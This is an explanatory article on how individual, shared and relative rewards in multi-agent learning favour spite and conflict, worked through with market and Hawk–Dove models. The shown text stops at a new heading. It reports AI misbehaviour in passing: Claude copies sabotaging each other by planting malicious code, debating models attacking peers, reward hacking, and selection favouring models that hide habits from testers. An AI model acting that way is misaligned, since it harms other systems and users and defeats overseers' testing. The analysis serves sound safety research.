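# How reward structure shapes conflict and honesty in multi-agent learning

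## Rewards, selection and conflict-prone behaviour

In multi-agent learning, a branch of machine learning, several AI agents act in one environment, and each agent's results depend partly on what the others do. The agents may be players in a simulated game, trading programs in one market, or copies of a language model editing the same code. Developers often improve them by reinforcement learning. After an agent acts, a scoring rule turns the outcome into a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common.

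A developer who trains several agents instead of one must decide whose outcomes count toward each agent's reward, as well as which outcomes earn it. An agent can be rewarded for its own result, for the group's result, or for finishing ahead of the others. The reward structure is the rule that determines this, and it influences the habits agents develop, including how readily they harm one another and how truthfully they report what they know.

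Clashes between agents already happen outside simulations. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) cites AI web crawlers that competed to download training data from small code-hosting sites and accidentally knocked some of the sites offline.

### How reward makes behaviour more frequent

An agent's policy assigns a probability to each action it could take in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is what it writes next. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the core of a widely used family of training methods, policy gradients, in one line:

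Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ is the network's adjustable weights, and π(a | s) is the probability of action a in situation s. The gradient term is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely, and Ψ is a score for how well the action turned out. The update makes the action more likely if Ψ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Training repeats this step, often over thousands or millions of batches.

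Ψ is usually an "advantage", the reward minus the agent's expected reward. Piche and colleagues estimate it by playing the same game several times from the same random seed and comparing each run with the average of the others. If three runs earn an agent 5, 7 and 9 points, the 9-point run has an advantage of 3, so training makes its actions more likely, while the 5-point run has an advantage of −3. This compares an agent only with itself, so it does not by itself reward the agent for outdoing other agents or holding them back.

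When an action earns reward, the training update strengthens whatever inside the network produced it. The essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* illustrates this with a circuit that makes an agent reach for nearby trash. If grabbing trash earns reward, training gives that circuit more influence. Training cannot reinforce behaviour that an agent never tries, so an agent that never sabotages a rival during training receives no reward for sabotage, however much reward it would have earned.

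Reward alone does not determine an agent's motive. One agent may block a rival to win the game and another because it values the rival's loss, but if they act the same way, they receive the same reward. A follow-up essay, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on the motive behind it.

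### Three levels of selection

Gradient updates are only one of the processes that make some behaviours more common than others. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what can go wrong when many agents interact, calls all such processes selection pressures. It compares gradient descent on one agent to the development of a single organism, and the choices of developers, consumers and regulators to the evolutionary forces that determine which organisms survive and reproduce.

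In a population of agents, successful strategies can spread through imitation, even if no model's weights change. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with strategies from three leading language models, some selfish and some written for the collective good. Agents were more likely to imitate strategies with higher payoffs. In larger groups, the population settled into a state where selfish strategies dominated and everyone did poorly.

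Developers and users also select models by keeping some and dropping others, which can work against the training reward. A developer who tests a model before release may discard a habit that training had reinforced, but *The behavioral selection model* warns that the same filter can favour models that hide the habit well. On the user side, *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) describes training language models to win over audiences in sales, elections and social media. Misalignment rose in nine of ten cases relative to the baseline. That comparison cannot separate the effect of competing from the effect of learning to persuade, but it suggests that selecting for audience approval can cause harm.

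Hammond and colleagues note that selection pressure differs from competitive pressure because agents can compete without adapting. In *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025), language models exaggerated their own contributions and attacked their peers when a prompt threatened the losers of a debate with elimination. The prompt changed the models' behaviour in that situation, but no training process was making the behaviour more common.

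### Absolute reward, relative reward and the kinds of game

An absolute reward depends only on the agent's own payoff, like a salesperson's commission on their own sales. A relative reward depends on how that payoff compares with other agents' payoffs, either as a difference or as a rank. A bonus for the month's top seller is relative, so someone can earn it even when everyone sells badly.

One number can cover much of this range. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024), two copies of a model bargain over a set of items. If one player's payoff is X and the other's is Y, the first player's reward is

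X + λ · Y, with λ between −1 and 1.

The weight λ sets how much the other player's payoff counts towards an agent's reward. At λ = 1 both players receive the total, at 0 each receives its own payoff, and at −1 each receives its own payoff minus the other's. If an agent earns 6 and its partner earns 4, the agent receives 10 at λ = 1, 6 at 0 and 2 at −1. At −1, the agent would also gain by giving up one point to reduce its partner's payoff by three. Reward by rank has no fixed λ, since only the order of finish matters.

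The effect of these rewards depends on the type of game. In a cooperative game everyone wants the same outcome, as when two rowers in one boat win or lose a race together. Hammond and colleagues point out that two agents who both want a prize only one can win have symmetric goals, not shared ones. In a zero-sum game, such as poker among friends, every gain for one side is an equal loss for the other. Mixed-motive games lie in between. For example, drivers on a busy road each want to get home quickly, but all want to avoid a crash.

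Some mixed-motive games are social dilemmas, where each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone acts that way. Hammond and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. This is convenient for one user, but if everybody had such an assistant, nobody could find a table. They define conflict broadly, as any outcome of a mixed-motive game that the parties could have improved for someone without making anyone else worse off, which includes overfishing a lake as well as war.

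The reward structure can turn one kind of game into another. Setting λ to 1 for both players makes the bargaining game cooperative, and setting it to −1 makes it zero-sum. But if a two-player game is already zero-sum, choosing between absolute reward and a reward for the difference does not change the players' incentives, because each player's loss is already the other's gain. The choice matters in mixed-motive games, which, according to Hammond and colleagues, make up the vast majority of real strategic interactions.

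### What counts as a conflict-prone disposition

A conflict-prone disposition is a lasting tendency, such as spite, aggression, vengefulness or deceit, that makes damaging conflict more likely across situations. Hammond and colleagues compare dispositions to character traits. A disposition can be largely independent of an agent's assigned goal and still affect how the agent pursues that goal. For example, two negotiating agents may have the same instructions, but only one may hold grudges.

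A disposition is different from a capability, though the two interact. For example, an agent may begin to deceive others regularly only once it can do so reliably. A disposition is also different from a single hostile act, as an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) illustrates. Three copies of a Claude model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. All the models tested soon took the others' work for deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage it by disabling accounts and planting malicious code. Incompatible instructions were enough to cause this, without any reward for beating the others.

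The models might all have seemed equally hostile in the first hour, but the outcomes differed widely. Of the 120 runs with Mythos 5, a recent and highly capable model, 98% ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Yet the stronger models often locked the others out before they negotiated, and Anthropic concludes that prosocial behaviour varies independently of other capabilities.

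Punishment is harder to tell apart from spite, since both can mean accepting a loss to hurt someone, but many forms of cooperation depend on punishment. Piche and colleagues call an agent robust if it stops cooperating once it has evidence that its partner is not cooperating; without that response, a selfish partner can exploit it indefinitely. *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection* (2026) shows in a mathematical model that, when the benefit of cooperating is at least twice what the cooperator gives up, raising the penalty on defectors raises the welfare of the whole population wherever punishers and defectors coexist. Hammond and colleagues accept that willingness to punish is often critical, but regard vengefulness as "a crude instrument" and would prefer penalties calibrated to avoid needless damage.

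An agent that punishes to deter should stop punishing when deterrence is impossible. But people often take revenge in economic games even when they know they will never meet the partner again, according to a 2019 review of research on revenge by Jackson and colleagues.

### Four routes to spite

Spite has received the closest analysis of these dispositions. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) recounts that biologists following W. D. Hamilton use the word for a willingness to harm oneself in order to harm another more. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023) instead defines it by motive: a spiteful agent wants, at least under some conditions, to frustrate what others want as an end in itself. It may direct this wish at everyone, at those who seem to have done wrong, or at members of a particular group. Because such an agent values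 the other side's losses, it minds a destructive fight less and finds victory more rewarding, so it has less reason to settle.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with catastrophic conflict involving AI, describes four ways in which training might produce this motive.

Spite can work as a commitment device. If others believe that an agent will accept heavy losses to hurt anyone who crosses it, they may give in to its demands, and the agent then scores well because of a preference that looks self-defeating. Economists study this with models in which agents act on their preferences while selection acts on the resulting payoffs. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) explains that a small departure from payoff-maximising behaviour directly lowers an agent's payoff by almost nothing, while the resulting change in the opponent's behaviour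 can raise it by more. The same effect can favour generosity. Whether selection favours spite or generosity depends on the game, and games like Chicken, where one player's boldness makes boldness less worthwhile for the other, tend to favour spite. In these models, selection does not favour such preferences if other agents cannot observe them.

In competitive tasks, a desire to harm others can serve as a direct proxy for reward. Suppose a developer keeps whichever agent finishes with the highest score. Lowering the others' scores improves an agent's chance of being kept, so an agent that values lowering them as an end in itself will do well even if this doesn't change what others believe. Evolutionary game theory offers theoretical support for this. In the standard model, strategies spread according to their payoffs in the population as a whole, and spiteful behaviour does not survive. J.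 Morgan and K. Steiglitz proposed a modified model in which growth depends on the difference between a player's payoff and its opponent's, which allows spite to evolve.

Training on human data can make a model prone to conflict even without competition between agents. A model trained to imitate a person who retaliates even when it brings no benefit may acquire a preference for retaliation, because that preference predicts the demonstrations well. Feedback from human raters could have the same effect. Human negotiators also tend to overestimate how far their interests are opposed (the fixed-pie error), and a model could learn to do the same.

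Finally, training might produce spite through faulty generalisation. The Center gives the example of agents that learn to cooperate under a threat of permanent punishment for any defection, a strategy called grim trigger. As long as everyone cooperates, nobody carries out the threat, so training never penalises its harshness. A single accidental defection after deployment could then trigger the punishment. A general wish to punish might also be simpler for a network to represent than a calculation of when punishment is useful. Learned habits may not spread far, however. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes models trained on tasks where cheating could earn reward. The results are consistent with a habit that spread only to tasks similar to the training ones, but also with a broader tendency to seek apparent success.

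All four routes are hypotheses about AI systems, supported mainly by game theory and analogy with people. The Center is not confident that developers could reduce spite in a system whose other goals had gone wrong.

### Does relative reward make agents more conflict-prone?

Hammond and colleagues find it plausible that humans evolved vengefulness, aggression, dishonesty and spite towards outsiders because these traits helped them compete. They suggest that AI training could favour similar traits if developers select agents on performance relative to others or give them directly opposed objectives. But the questions they called "largely unanswered" in 2025 included whether agents rewarded on relative performance are more conflict-prone than those rewarded on absolute performance.

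Of the four routes to conflict-prone behaviour, only the use of harm as a proxy for reward depends directly on competition. Commitment can favour spite under purely absolute reward, and human data and faulty generalisation can operate under either absolute or relative reward. Piche and colleagues also found that absolute reward made language models greedy in social dilemmas. Isolating the effect of relative reward would require agents that start from the same model and play the same games, differing only in how their payoffs are converted into reward.

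Even a clear difference during training would not show whether the agents had acquired a lasting disposition. *The behavioral selection model* allows for motives that operate only in some contexts, so an agent might be ruthless in a tournament and considerate everywhere else. The essay also gives a reason to expect more general motives when training is varied, because a motive that helps in many tasks is reinforced in all of them, whereas a habit that suits one task is reinforced only there. An agent trained on many different competitive games might therefore acquire a general interest in others' losses, while an agent trained on one game would just learn to play it.

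*SPIRAL* (2025) trains language models by having them play zero-sum language games against copies of themselves, and the resulting gains in reasoning carry over broadly across different models. Such training is meant to teach something that remains useful outside the game. Developers therefore have a practical reason to ask, as Hammond and colleagues do, whether training's effects on cooperation also persist after further fine-tuning and on tasks unlike those the agents trained on.

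## Calculating whether a reward scheme pays agents to harm each other

Only experiments can show whether a trained agent has become spiteful, but a developer can calculate in advance whether a reward structure pays for harm. Take an action that costs the agent using it c points and costs one opponent h points. If the agent's reward is its own payoff plus λ times the opponent's, the action changes that reward by −c − λh. The agent therefore gains from it when

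−λh > c.

If λ is zero or positive, the left side cannot be positive, so it is never worthwhile for an agent to sacrifice any of its own reward to harm the opponent. At λ = −1, doing so is worthwhile whenever the opponent loses more than the agent does. At λ = −0.5, the opponent must lose more than twice as much as the agent.

The same inequality covers harmful actions that profit the agent, for which c is negative. Suppose an action earns the agent 1 point and makes the opponent lose 3, so that c = −1. The agent gains from it at any λ below 1/3, including λ = 0. The assistant that reserves every table in town is in this position, because its reward neither encourages nor discourages causing losses to others. Absolute reward removes the incentive to give up points to harm an opponent, but the agent still gains from harmful actions that earn it points.

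With more than two agents, a simple relative reward is the agent's own payoff minus the average payoff of the others. In a game with n agents, each of the other n − 1 makes up 1/(n − 1) of that average. Costing one of them h points therefore raises the agent's reward by h/(n − 1), and the action pays when

h > c(n − 1).

Suppose an attack takes c = 1 point from the attacker and h = 3 points from the victim, and each agent's reward is its own score minus the average of the others' scores. With two agents, the attacker loses 1 point and gains 3 from the victim's loss, for a net gain of 2. With four, the others' average falls by 1, so the attacker breaks even. With ten, their average falls by only a third of a point, so the attacker ends up two thirds of a point worse off.

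Adding agents therefore weakens the incentive to attack any one of them, but not the incentive to harm all of them at once. If an action takes h points from every other agent, as overloading a shared server might, their average falls by the full h. The action then benefits the agent that takes it when h exceeds c, however many agents there are.

### Two sellers in one market

In a simple Cournot duopoly, two sellers with no costs each decide how much of the same good to produce. The price is 12 minus their total output, so if they produce q₁ and q₂ units, the first seller's profit is q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂).

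Suppose each seller produces 4 units. The price is 4 and each earns 16. If one seller raises its output to 5, the price falls to 3, so that seller earns 15 and its rival earns 12. In the terms used above, c = 1 and h = 4, so the increase is worthwhile for the seller at any λ below −1/4. A smaller increase does more harm relative to the seller's own loss. Going from 4 to 4.1 units reduces the seller's earnings by 0.01 and the rival's by 0.4, which is worthwhile at any λ below −0.025. For any negative λ, some increase in output is therefore worthwhile.

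To find where the increases stop, take the output that maximises a seller's reward for a given output of its rival:

q₁ = (12 − (1 + λ)q₂) / 2.

If both sellers have the same λ and follow this rule, each produces 12/(3 + λ). These outputs form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither seller can increase its reward by changing only its own output. At λ = 1, where reward is fully shared, each produces 3 units and earns 18, but any other split of the same 6 units is also an equilibrium. At λ = 0, each produces 4 and earns 16. At λ = −1, each produces 6, the price falls to zero and neither earns anything.

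Each seller loses 2 points when the reward changes from shared to individual, and another 16 when it changes from individual to strictly opposed. At λ = −1, the rival's output also drops out of the formula, so a seller's best choice is 6 units whatever the rival does. Producing less would therefore not lead the rival to produce less.

Adding sellers would not fix this market, because extra output lowers the price for all of them. With ten sellers on absolute reward, each earns about 1.2. If each seller's reward is instead its profit minus the average profit of the other nine, that reward equals the price multiplied by the gap between the seller's output and the others' average output. When everyone produces the same amount, the gap is zero, so a lower price doesn't reduce a seller's relative reward, and producing slightly more puts it ahead. The incentive to produce more disappears only when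 the price reaches zero, even though the weight on each rival's profit is just −1/9.

Relative reward can also prevent cooperation that selfish agents would easily achieve. *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) gives a game with two actions, A and B. Two players who choose A earn 4 each, and two who choose B earn nothing. If one chooses A and the other B, the A player gets 1 and the B player gets 2. A selfish player should choose A whatever the other does. But against an A player, switching from A to B loses the switcher 2 points and the opponent 3, so under strictly opposed reward both players choose B and get zero. By the harm inequality, the switch increases the switcher's reward once λ falls below −2/3. Self-interest and the common good agree in this game, so it is not a social dilemma, and cooperation fails only because players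 are rewarded for winning.

Raising λ for everyone can lower payoffs if the equilibrium is unstable, as Milchtaich (2012) shows in *Comparative statics of altruism and spite*. An equilibrium is stable, roughly, if each player's best response leads back towards it when others drift slightly away. At a stable equilibrium, a gradual increase in a shared λ raises payoffs or leaves them unchanged. One of Milchtaich's examples is another pair of sellers, whose price follows a curve instead of a straight line. Their market has two equilibria, and as λ rises, profits rise at the stable one and fall at the unstable one. The straight-line market has a single, stable equilibrium for any λ from −1 up to just below 1, so its profits rise steadily with λ.

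### Why small populations favour harm

The weight on others' payoff can be negative even if no one wrote it into the reward. Evolutionary biologists encountered this problem when studying which strategies can resist invasion. John Maynard Smith originally defined an evolutionarily stable strategy as one that does better than any rare alternative once nearly everyone uses it, assuming an infinite population. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, extended the definition to finite populations and found that stable players become "spiteful", acting to lower their competitors' payoffs as well as to raise their own. This spite grows stronger as the population shrinks.

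The reason is that an agent never plays against itself. Neill (2004), in *Evolutionary stability for large populations*, writes out the average payoffs when N agents all play one another in pairs. Suppose that one of them, the mutant, pays c in every game to cost its opponent h. The mutant's average falls by c. Each ordinary agent meets the mutant in one of its N − 1 games, so its average falls by h/(N − 1). The mutant finishes ahead if

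h > c(N − 1),

which is the inequality for a reward that subtracts the others' average. Rearranging Neill's formulas for a single mutant gives the same answer for any pair of strategies: selection on absolute payoff within a population of N acts like a weight of −1/(N − 1) on each opponent. If a developer plays four agents against each other and copies those with the higher scores, harm that costs 1 point breaks even at 3, although every score is simply the agent's own payoff.

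With only two agents, the weight is −1. As Duersch and colleagues explain, Schaffer's condition then amounts to finding an action that no opponent can beat in a direct comparison of payoffs. For the two sellers, that action is producing 6 units. Against a rival producing 4, a seller producing 6 brings the price down to 2 and earns 12, while the rival earns 8. The seller could have earned 16 by also producing 4. *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* (Schaffer, 1989) applied this reasoning to firms with market power. A firm that gives up profit in this way is less likely to survive than if it had maximised profit, but more likely to survive than its competitors.

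Konrad and Morath (2013) apply the same logic to war in *Evolutionary determinants of war*, using Schaffer's concept to study small sets of players, such as countries in one region. They find that players with evolutionarily stable preferences reject peaceful divisions of a resource and choose violence in more cases than ordinarily self-interested players would.

As N grows, the weight −1/(N − 1) approaches zero. With a few hundred agents it can be ignored if harming others lowers an agent's own reward. If it doesn't (c = 0), the inequality holds for every N. In an example from Neill, a mutant earns 2 against ordinary agents, the same as they earn against each other, while an ordinary agent earns 0 against the mutant. A single mutant therefore always scores slightly above the rest, even in a population of millions. Mutants do badly against each other, and they lose this advantage once there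 are three of them. Even a few mutants can matter, though, because Neill adds a second type that does extremely well alongside the first, and together they take over a population that would have looked safe in the infinite model.

### Local comparison in a large population

Schaffer's effect disappears in an infinite population. In the standard model, the replicator equation, a strategy's share grows in proportion to the difference between its average payoff and the average payoff of the whole population. One spiteful agent can harm only a vanishing fraction of an infinite population, so it loses c without lowering the population's average, and spite cannot spread.

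Morgan and Steiglitz (2003), in *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation*, changed what each agent is compared with. In their model two agents play, and the one with the lower payoff may switch to the other's strategy. They also allow mixtures of this local comparison with the standard one, using a number α that runs from 0 (entirely standard) to 1 (entirely local). The population then behaves as if the payoff in each game were

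own payoff − α × opponent's payoff.

So α is simply −λ, and it comes from the way strategies replace one another. The agents' own payoffs are the same throughout.

Morgan and Steiglitz illustrate the model with the Hawk–Dove game, in which two players contest something worth V. Two Doves share it, and a Hawk takes it from a Dove. Two Hawks fight and average (V − C)/2 each, where C is the damage from the fight. With V = 1 and C = 2, the standard model settles at half Hawks and half Doves, and every player averages 0.25. Under purely local comparison, a Hawk that meets a Dove scores 1 to the Dove's 0, so the Dove may become a Hawk, but the Hawk never becomes a Dove. Two Hawks score the same, so neither changes. Hawks therefore take over and average −0.5 each. Once Hawks are more than half the population, they earn less on average than the remaining Doves, but they keep spreading because a Hawk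 always outscores a Dove when the two meet.

A partly local comparison can produce the same result. Morgan and Steiglitz simulated 1,000 players with V = 0.4 and C = 0.6. The population settled at 667 Hawks when α = 0 and at 815 when α = 0.1. At α = 0.2, the Doves died out. Morgan and Steiglitz expect α to be small in nature, since one contest seldom decides whether an animal reproduces. In AI training, the developer chooses α. A procedure that pits two agents against each other and overwrites the loser with a copy of the winner has α = 1, regardless of the size of the population.

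Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, argue that an animal harming others at random in a small population is selfish rather than spiteful. The harm reduces the competition its own offspring face, and when Patel and colleagues count this benefit, the animal gains overall. They say earlier biologists missed this gain because they measured relatedness against a population average that included the animal itself. In a population of N animals, that method gives the animal a negative relatedness of −1/(N − 1) to everyone else. They also reworked a well-known model of animals that hold larger territories than they need, and obtained the same territory size as the original paper, which had called the behaviour spiteful.

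So the dispute doesn't change the prediction about behaviour, but it does affect what a developer should expect once standing is no longer rewarded. An agent that harms others only to improve its standing would then have no reason to continue.

### Spite that pays under absolute selection

Negative weights can also spread in a large population where only an agent's own payoff affects its survival. The example of the two sellers can be used to quantify this commitment route to spite. Here λ describes what an agent tries to maximise, while selection depends only on profit.

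Imagine many sellers who meet at random in pairs, all with λ = 0 and all earning 16. One seller with λ = −0.5 appears, and its rivals can see what it wants. Each side follows the output rule with its own λ:

spiteful seller: q₁ = (12 − 0.5q₂) / 2

ordinary seller: q₂ = (12 − q₁) / 2

In the solution, the spiteful seller produces about 5.14 units and the ordinary one 3.43, at a price of 3.43. The spiteful seller earns about 17.6 and its rival 11.8. The spiteful seller loses some profit by producing more than is best for it, but the rival anticipates this and produces less, which more than makes up the loss. Since 17.6 is more than the 16 that ordinary sellers each earn when competing with each other, the spiteful type spreads.

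As spiteful sellers become common, they meet each other more often, and two of them earn only 11.5 each. An ordinary seller earns slightly more against a spiteful one, 11.8, so the spiteful type does not take over entirely. If these are the only two types, they balance when about 87% of sellers are spiteful. Both types then average about 12.3, well below the 16 that everyone earned at the start.

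If λ can take any value, the population is stable only at λ = −1/3. Suppose the residents all have weight λ. When a newcomer produces q units, each resident it meets responds with 6 − (1 + λ)q/2 units, so the newcomer earns 6q − (1 − λ)q²/2. This profit is highest at q = 6/(1 − λ), and the residents are safe from newcomers only if they already produce that amount. They produce 12/(3 + λ) units, so λ must be −1/3. Each seller then produces 4.5 units and earns 13.5. A newcomer with λ = 0 would earn 12.96 and one with λ = −0.5 would earn 13.39, so neither can get established.

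| Weights (λ) of the two sellers | Outputs | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 3 and 3 | 6 | 18 and 18 |
| 0 and 0 | 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 and 16 |
| −1/3 and −1/3 | 4.5 and 4.5 | 3 | 13.5 and 13.5 |
| −0.5 and 0 | 5.14 and 3.43 | 3.43 | 17.6 and 11.8 |
| −0.5 and −0.5 | 4.8 and 4.8 | 2.4 | 11.5 and 11.5 |
| −1 and −1 | 6 and 6 | 0 | 0 and 0 |

Whether selection favours spite or generosity depends on how one agent's action affects the other's incentives. Actions are strategic substitutes if more from one player makes it less worthwhile for the other to do more. The sellers' outputs are substitutes, since a flooded market is a poor place to sell an extra unit. Actions are strategic complements if more from one player makes more from the other worthwhile, as when two people carry a piano. Alger (2022), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, a survey of this literature, considers payoffs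 of the form

(m + ky)x − x²,

where x is the player's own action, y is the other player's and k measures the effect of one on the other. For k between −1 and 1, leaving out zero, the only stable weight is k/(2 − k), which always has the same sign as k. The two sellers have k = −1, on the edge of that range, and the formula agrees with the −1/3 just worked out.

As Alger recounts, Bester and Güth first studied this game with weights between 0 and 1, which ruled out spite. Bolle and Possajennikov then allowed negative weights and found that spite is stable wherever actions are substitutes.

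The strength of the effect varies a good deal. Alger's own example is two people fishing in one lake, with m = 10 and k = −1/2, so each person's effort reduces the other's return half as strongly as in the market. A newcomer with λ = −0.5 still gains, but earns only 16.02 instead of 16, and the stable weight is −0.2. When efforts are complements, the stable weight is positive. For example, if two selfish teammates have m = 12 and k = 1/2, they each put in 8 units of effort and get 64. At the stable weight of +1/3, they each put in 9 units and get 67.5. A teammate who visibly cares about the other's payoff works harder, which leads the other to work harder too, so absolute selection makes both of them kinder.

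This process can also favour distortions other than spite. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, show that in almost every game, for almost every way of distorting a player's goals, some amount of the distortion raises the player's true payoff. As with commitment through spite, a small distortion has almost no direct effect on that payoff, but the opponent's response can have a larger one. In almost every case that response helps the player if the distortion goes one way and hurts if it goes the other, so a small distortion in the helpful direction leaves the player better off. The proof needs actions that can vary continuously, as output can. It does not cover games with a short list of moves, or players who are already at the limit of what they can do.

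Overconfidence is one of the distortions that Heifetz and colleagues examine. A seller who cares only about profit but wrongly believes that the price will be 13.7 minus total output would produce 5.14 units against an ordinary rival, the same as the spiteful seller. If overconfidence were the only distortion, the sellers would settle at an overestimate of 2.4, and each would produce 4.8 units and earn 11.5, less than they earn at the stable level of spite. A developer who finds trained agents overproducing therefore cannot conclude that they are spiteful.

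Heifetz and colleagues also apply their result to delegation. A person can usually gain by hiring someone with different preferences to play on their behalf. For example, an owner who cares only about profit can earn more by sending a visibly spiteful agent into the market. But if both owners do this and choose the stable weight, each earns 13.5, compared with 16 if both had used selfish agents. Companies that deploy trading or negotiating agents could therefore face a social dilemma over which preferences to give their agents, even if training involved no tournament.

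### When others cannot see an agent's preferences

All of this depends on the rival's response. Suppose sellers cannot see each other's preferences, and one seller with λ = −0.5 enters a large population with λ = 0. Its rival expects an ordinary opponent and produces 4 units. The spiteful seller's best output is then 5, and the price is 3. It earns 15, less than the 16 that ordinary sellers earn from each other, so selection removes it. Its rival earns only 12, but so few sellers in a large population meet the spiteful seller that the average does not change.

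Alger sets out the general result that, with hidden preferences, random matching and a large population, agents that maximise their own payoff resist any newcomer that behaves differently. Ok and Vega-Redondo proved a version for finite populations that are large enough. It can fail in small ones, as the example of the two sellers shows. The hidden spiteful seller gives up 1 to reduce its rival's payoff by 4, so by the finite-population inequality it still earns more than the others if there are fewer than five sellers. Among four, it averages 15 while the others average 14.7. Hiding preferences removes the commitment advantage but leaves Schaffer's effect in place.

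When players' preferences are neither fully visible nor fully hidden, the quality of the information seems to matter more than how often players receive it. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found in 2007 that a strict Nash equilibrium, in which anyone who deviates loses, can become unstable if players receive a signal that fully reveals their opponent's preferences, even if they seldom receive it. *A note on evolution of preferences* shows that if the signal is almost uninformative, every strict Nash equilibrium is stable no matter how often the signal arrives. However, in a case that Heifetz and colleagues work through, the population does not converge on payoff-maximising behaviour even though players see each other's bias with a bounded random error.

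Agents also do not need to inspect each other's goals. Heifetz and colleagues point out that players who know little about each other can reach the same equilibrium by adjusting over several rounds. Suppose the ordinary seller knows nothing about its rival and makes the best reply to the rival's last output. It begins at 4 units. The spiteful seller replies with 5, the ordinary one drops to 3.5, the spiteful one rises to 5.125 and the ordinary one falls to about 3.44. After two rounds, their outputs are almost what they would have been if each had known the other's goals. Similarly, Alger shows that biologists' models of negotiation, in which animals inherit a rule for responding to a partner's last move, lead to the same equations as models of visible altruism and spite.

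This matters for learning agents because they adapt to what others did last time. If agents meet the same opponents repeatedly and learn from them, a developer may create the conditions for commitment even after hiding every agent's prompt and weights from the others. Shuffling opponents and hiding their identities would weaken the effect, but it would also make it harder for agents to reward cooperation and punish failure to cooperate.

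How agents are matched can also change the answer. The models so far pair agents at random, so a rare type almost never meets its own kind. Alger also considers populations in which a rare type meets its own kind with probability r. With hidden preferences, the sellers' stable output is then 12/(3 + r), which is the earlier formula with r in place of λ. If each seller always meets a copy of itself, r is 1 and the stable output is the cooperative 3 units. A developer who scores whole policies by how well each does against its own copies is therefore selecting for cooperation. Ordinary self-play updates do not do this by themselves, because each copy's update treats the other copy's behaviour as fixed.

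Developers who let agents choose their partners should not count on this to weed out the harmful ones. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) finds that, under partner choice, selection need not favour either purely selfish or purely efficient preferences. When preferences are hidden, the type that keeps its advantage combines efficiency with parochialism, a selfishness on behalf of one's own group. *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks* (Fulker, Forber and colleagues, 2021) shows that agents can come to harm others at a loss to themselves when the pattern of who interacts with whom evolves along with behaviour.

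### Checking for competition hidden in the baseline

A training run can contain relative reward that nobody intended. Policy-gradient methods usually get the advantage by subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the agent's expected reward, from each reward. Suppose that a developer pays each agent its own payoff, collects N rewards into a group and subtracts the group's mean. If the group contains the opponent's reward from the same game, this step makes the reward relative. The result is an original derivation, not a finding from the works discussed above, and it takes one line of algebra. For an agent with reward r₁ in a group with rewards r₁ to r_N,

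r₁ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N)/N = ((N − 1)/N) × [r₁ − (r₂ + … + r_N)/(N − 1)].

The factor in front of the bracket shrinks every advantage equally, so it does not affect which actions training favours. Inside the bracket, every other reward has a weight of −1/(N − 1). Rewards from separate games do not depend on what the agent did, so they add noise without changing its incentives. The opponent's reward from the same game does depend on it. The agent's effective λ towards that opponent is therefore

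λ = −1/(N − 1).

Selection in a finite population creates the same weight, because in both cases the agent's score is measured against an average that the agent can lower.

Suppose two sellers each produce 4 units and earn 16. If one of them raises its output to 5, it earns 15 and the other earns 12. If the group consists of these two rewards, its mean is 13.5 and the first seller's advantage is +1.5, so training makes the higher output more common even though it reduced that seller's reward by 1. If the baseline instead comes from separate games in which sellers earned 16 on average, the advantage is −1 and training discourages the same action.

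With groups of two, λ is −1, and if the sellers keep learning until neither can improve, both end with zero profit, even though the written reward is purely individual. Larger groups weaken this effect because most of the group comes from other games. Pooling two separate markets gives N = 4 and λ = −1/3, and each seller ends with a profit of 13.5. Pooling eight markets gives N = 16 and λ = −1/15, and the profit rises to about 15.6. A large group gives no protection if all N agents share one game and an action can harm all of them at once, as the market with ten sellers showed.

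Some methods also divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of two, the agent with the higher reward then gets +1 and the other gets −1, whether the rewards were 15 and 12 or 2 and 1. This turns an individual reward into a reward for beating the other agent.

A baseline avoids the problem if the agent's action cannot influence it. Subtracting it then leaves the average direction of learning unchanged, because it favours no action over any other. Piche and colleagues used a baseline of this kind, taken from other runs of the same game. The greed they found in language models is therefore what one would expect at λ = 0, and hidden competition need not have contributed to it.

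To check an existing training run, a developer can take one logged group and add 1 point to the opponent's reward from the same game. The agent's advantage, before any division by the standard deviation, should not change. If it falls, the developer can restore the original numbers, add 1 point to the agent's own reward, and divide the first change in advantage by the second. In a group of four, the changes are −1/4 and +3/4, so the effective λ is −1/3. Computing each agent's baseline only from other games makes the ratio zero.

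## Training agents under individual, shared and opposed rewards

The calculations above show which behaviour a reward structure favours, but agents still have to find that behaviour by trial and error. Researchers have been testing whether they do since at least the 1990s. Piche and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Sandholm and Crites in which small neural networks learned to play selfishly in a repeated social dilemma. From about 2015, deep neural networks let researchers run such tests in video games, with agents that learned from the images on the screen.

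### Pong and apple gathering

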